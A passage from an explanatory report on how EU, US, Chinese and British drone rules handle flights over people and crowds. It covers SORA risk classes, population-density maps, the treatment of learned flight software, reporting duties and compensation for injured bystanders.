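Over the streets, the parachute does not change the assurance level, because the air risk alone is enough to require level IV. An operator who wants to save money therefore has little reason to fit one, although it would protect people below. Over the crowd, the same parachute lowers the level by one or two steps.

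A larger or faster drone starts in a higher risk class. Amazon's MK30 cruises at about 30 m/s, so it belongs at best in the second column, where the class is 7 over a dense city centre and 8 over a crowd. SORA only covers flights with a final class of 7 or lower, so the operator of a class 8 flight must lower the class by at least one point or move to the certified category, which requires a type certificate for the design and a certificate for the operator. SORA has no class for a drone more than 3 metres across flying over a crowd. EU law separately requires a certified design for any drone of 3 metres or more that its maker intends for flight over gatherings.

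### What the assurance level demands

The level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives on matters such as maintenance, crew training, radio links and bad weather. In the EU it also determines who checks the design. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) lets national authorities accept the designer's own statement up to level III. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate. A high-grade parachute or containment system needs EASA's verification at any level.

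EASA is stricter than the FAA about accepting flight tests as evidence. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) allows an approach based on functional tests only up to level III. The medical drone would therefore need an analysis of its design as well as a record of flight hours.

People near the route get weaker protection than people under it. SORA requires only the lowest grade of containment for a drone of up to 1 metre, whatever the assurance level, if no open-air gathering of more than 40,000 people is within a kilometre. An audience of 20,000 beside a light show therefore does not raise the requirement. JARUS does advise show operators to examine faults that several drones share, the kind that brought down drones together in Orlando.

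### Maps that miss the crowd

The calculation depends on population density. Cernan, Denele and Markert, two consultants and an employee of a drone operator, argue that the population maps exaggerate the risk in thinly settled areas. SORA recommends a grid of 200-metre squares for low flights. One house with four residents in an otherwise empty square kilometre gives a density of 4 people per km² on a 1-kilometre grid but 100 on the finer one. Because SORA uses the highest value, the drone in their example moves from level III to level IV, which in the EU means it needs an EASA report instead of a statement.

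They propose averaging each of the densest squares with its eight neighbours and lowering the class by one if the average falls into a lower band. In their example, a square with five residents drops from 125 people per km² to under 50. The proposal is reasonable for scattered farms, but they would make the step optional because averaging sometimes raises the density. Operators would then use it only when it lowers the class.

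Coarse grids can also understate population density. Finland lets operators use 1-kilometre squares until a finer public grid is available. A housing estate with 3,000 residents beside a large park scores 5 on that grid. If all the residents live within one 200-metre square, a 200-metre grid gives 75,000 people per km² and a score of 7.

Underestimating the number of people below is the more serious error for bystanders. The Europe-wide map uses the 2021 census, which records where people live. EASA's *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025) compare it to a picture of the population at night and warn that it can be badly wrong for parks, beaches and sports venues. EASA therefore adds a land-use map that marks such places, along with major stations and commercial areas, as probably more crowded than the census data show. National authorities may assign these places a high density,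 and operators can then argue that fewer people will be there when they fly.

Roads get no such correction, because EASA judged it too conservative to require a check at every crossing. Residential districts count as doubtful only where census data are missing, even though EASA acknowledges that the map may underestimate daytime numbers in city centres with many visitors. The map can therefore show an old town full of tourists at the density of its few residents. EASA has left maps that change with the time of day to a later project.

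### Learned software under EU law

SORA applies to all levels of automation, but none of its 17 objectives mentions learned components. One calls for automatic protection against human errors, while errors by a neural network fall under the general objective on system safety and reliability. At assurance level III, an operator needs to meet that objective only at its lowest grade, so a drone with a learned flight controller could fly over a suburb with only its designer's declaration that the system meets the objective. The national authority may still ask for the evidence.

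The EU AI Act's detailed duties on training data, human oversight and robustness do not apply directly to AI safety components in drones. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products that need outside assessment. Drones are on the list of products, but in the part for sectors with their own safety regimes. For drones, the European Commission must instead take the duties into account when it writes aviation rules. The duties would reach a drone's obstacle detector through EASA's proposals on trustworthy AI, described earlier. The Act's rules on biometric identification apply to a police drone that recognises faces in a crowd, but they do not cover flight safety.

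### The four US categories

The FAA's rule for small drones, Part 107, limits flight over people mainly according to how badly the drone would injure someone it hit. It covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) that are normally flown within sight of the pilot or an observer.

| Category | Requirement for the drone | Open-air gatherings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 0.55 pounds (250 g), no exposed blades that would cut skin | Sustained flight only with Remote ID |
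| 2 | Injury no worse than a rigid object with 11 foot-pounds, no exposed blades, declaration accepted by the FAA | Sustained flight only with Remote ID |
| 3 | The same with 25 foot-pounds | No flight |
| 4 | Airworthiness certificate, flight as its manual allows | Sustained flight only with Remote ID |

Remote ID is a radio broadcast of the drone's identity and position. Away from gatherings, a Category 3 drone may pass briefly over people, or fly over a closed site where everyone present knows about the flight. "Sustained" flight means hovering, circling or passing back and forth, so a single pass over a festival does not count as sustained flight for the other categories.

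The rule thus allows a qualifying drone to hover over a concert if it broadcasts who is flying it, whereas the EU's open category forbids the flight. Remote ID helps police find a reckless pilot but does not make a falling drone less dangerous. The injury limit protects the people below, and the cadaver tests suggest it is demanding. The rule does not set a crowd size for an open-air gathering, so the FAA judges each case. A separate restriction bans drones within three nautical miles of stadiums with 30,000 or more seats during major league games.

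The first three categories cover what happens when a drone hits someone, not how it decides where to fly, so drones with learned and hand-written planners must pass the same test. The test suits a 1 kg drone better than a 20 kg one, which could hardly pass. Heavier delivery drones such as the MK30 are outside Part 107 and fly under air-carrier certificates and exemptions.

### Part 108

The proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case waivers with general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes two kinds of approval. Operating permits would cover lower-risk work of limited scale, including some parcel delivery. Operating certificates would cover larger or more complex operations and bring closer FAA oversight. According to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), operators would also have to train staff, keep detailed records and guard against cyberattacks.

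The FAA's proposal divides the ground into five categories by population density, from remote land to the densest city districts. It relies on a federal data set, LandScan USA, that estimates where people are both by day and at night, which avoids the main weakness of the European census map. The data set still would not show a street party. According to the FAA's summary, the proposal would prohibit flights over large open-air gatherings such as concerts, sports events and crowded parks, but the operator would have to know that the gathering is there.

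Manufacturers would declare that the drone meets industry standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. How learned software is treated would therefore depend largely on those standards, and ASTM's standard for runtime monitors could be one of them. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the whole operation, and "flight coordinators" would watch many drones at once, so the limits of human attention described earlier also matter for regulation.

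DroneXL (2026) reports that more than half of about 3,100 substantive comments on the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule concerned the right of way between drones and other aircraft, and that the FAA reopened the comment period twice. An executive order had set a deadline of 2 April 2026, by DLA Piper's calculation. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House on 10 July without making the text public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still there on 3 December, with a deadline of 7 December. Under the proposal, drones would lose their special right of way over the densest areas, but the final rule may differ on this and other points.

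### China and the United Kingdom

Chinese companies already deliver by drone among apartment towers. Meituan, a food-delivery company, began flying meals in Shenzhen in 2021 and reported more than 450,000 orders on 53 routes by the end of 2024. Its drones typically fly fixed routes to pick-up kiosks instead of lowering the box over a garden or pavement. The kiosk keeps people out from under the drone during the last few metres of its descent, when neither a parachute nor a backup controller has time to work. Meituan's order count, like Wing's, doesn't show how often the drones fail.

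China's main drone law is a set of interim regulations from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, in force since January 2024. Drones with a take-off weight above 25 kg need airworthiness approval, and lighter ones must meet a mandatory national standard that covers geofencing, remote identification and emergency behaviour. Commercial operators need a certificate from the civil aviation authority for all but the smallest drones.

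In China, a light drone may fly in designated airspace below 120 metres without prior approval, but its operator must apply before flying it over a gathered crowd, dropping objects or launching a swarm. Flights over crowds are therefore reviewed individually, with no fixed injury limit. The aviation authority's own rules use the same open, specific and certified categories as Europe, and its staff and employees of the courier SF Express contributed to SORA 2.5. The national standard requires tests of the finished product and sets no separate requirements for learned software.

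The United Kingdom kept the structure of the EU's drone rules after leaving. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) forbids flights over crowds in the open category, even with a drone under 250 grams. Since April 2025 it has assessed riskier flights with its own version of SORA 2.5. In central London, Wing has flown blood samples between Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in a trial that began in 2024. The route is short and fixed, which makes it easier to survey than a network of home deliveries. The CAA's published AI strategy sets out principles but no threshold that a neural network must meet.

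### Reporting, investigation and compensation

In the United States, a pilot under Part 107 must report a crash to the FAA within ten days if it passes the injury or damage threshold described earlier. An operator must notify the NTSB immediately if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate or approval is substantially damaged. The NTSB's decisions on two Amazon incidents fit these thresholds. It investigated the two crane strikes at Tolleson, which left the drones unable to fly, but declined to investigate the cable strike in Waco, after which Amazon reported a safe landing.

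None of these thresholds depends on what failed. If a perception network misses a cable and the drone only breaks a propeller over an empty lawn, the public may never learn of it, although the same network may fly over a street next. EU law has a similar gap. For drones that need neither a certificate nor a declaration, its general reporting duty applies only if someone dies or is seriously hurt, or if a crewed aircraft is involved. In practice, the British AAIB has also investigated accidents that hurt no one, including those at the Durham light show and with the police drone in West Bridgford, so outsiders know why those drones fell.

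An injured bystander's chance of compensation depends heavily on the country.

| Place | Basis of the claim against the operator | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually negligence under state law | Part 107 requires none |
| European Union | National law, in Germany liability without fault | Compulsory for commercial flights |
| United Kingdom | Civil Aviation Act 1982, liability without proof of negligence | Compulsory for commercial flights |
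| China | Civil Code, liability unless the victim caused the harm on purpose | Compulsory for commercial flights |

The British and Chinese provisions come from general aircraft laws, and courts have rarely tested their use for small drones. The EU requires light aircraft to have insurance cover of at least 750,000 special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund, or roughly a million US dollars.

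In the United States, an injured person normally has to show that someone was careless. That is feasible in a case like Orlando, where investigators found wrong settings and a skipped check. It is much harder if a neural network failed to detect a person and nobody can identify a faulty line of code. Federal law also bars the NTSB's conclusions on probable cause from damages suits, although both sides may use its factual findings. The victim then needs the company's logs and an expert who can interpret them.

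The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume that the product was defective once the victim has shown that a defect is likely. A crash victim could therefore win without explaining why the network made the error.

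### Too slow or too weak

Drone companies say the rules hold back useful services. Lisa Ellman, head of the Commercial Drone Alliance, an industry group, said in FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* that operators "feel the consequences of no action every day". In statements collected by the U.S. Department of Transportation, her group blames outdated regulation for delaying medical deliveries, emergency response and inspections. In Europe, Traficom's *SORA 2.5* gives a processing time of about 12 months for applications in the specific category. On the earlier illustrative figures, a year's wait can lead to more deaths than it prevents if the drone would fly over a quiet suburb and replace a customer's car trip.

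Those who find the rules too weak can cite the regulators' own documents. EASA warns that its density data can be wrong in the places where crowds form. SORA lets a designer vouch for its own software up to level III and puts sparse and packed crowds in the same class. In the United States, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association saw a systemic problem in the Tolleson crashes, and Ryan reports that congressional auditors found gaps in the FAA's planning. Even CSIS, which expects large benefits from Part 108, says they depend on getting the safety architecture right.

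The two complaints are compatible. A twelve-month wait does not make a drone safer, and deciding faster on a suburban route does not reduce protection for people at a festival. Much of the US delay also comes from the dispute over right of way, which concerns pilots more than pedestrians. Regulators could approve routes over streets with few people more quickly and still refuse flights over crowds unless the drone's design has passed EASA-style verification.

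The harder disagreement is over who must know that a crowd has formed. Under SORA, operators should have a procedure for finding scheduled open-air gatherings near the route, but this would miss a spontaneous demonstration. Live phone data could reveal such crowds, but operators would have to pay for it. The drone's own camera could also check for them, but bystanders' safety would then depend on a learned component that is least reliable over crowds.
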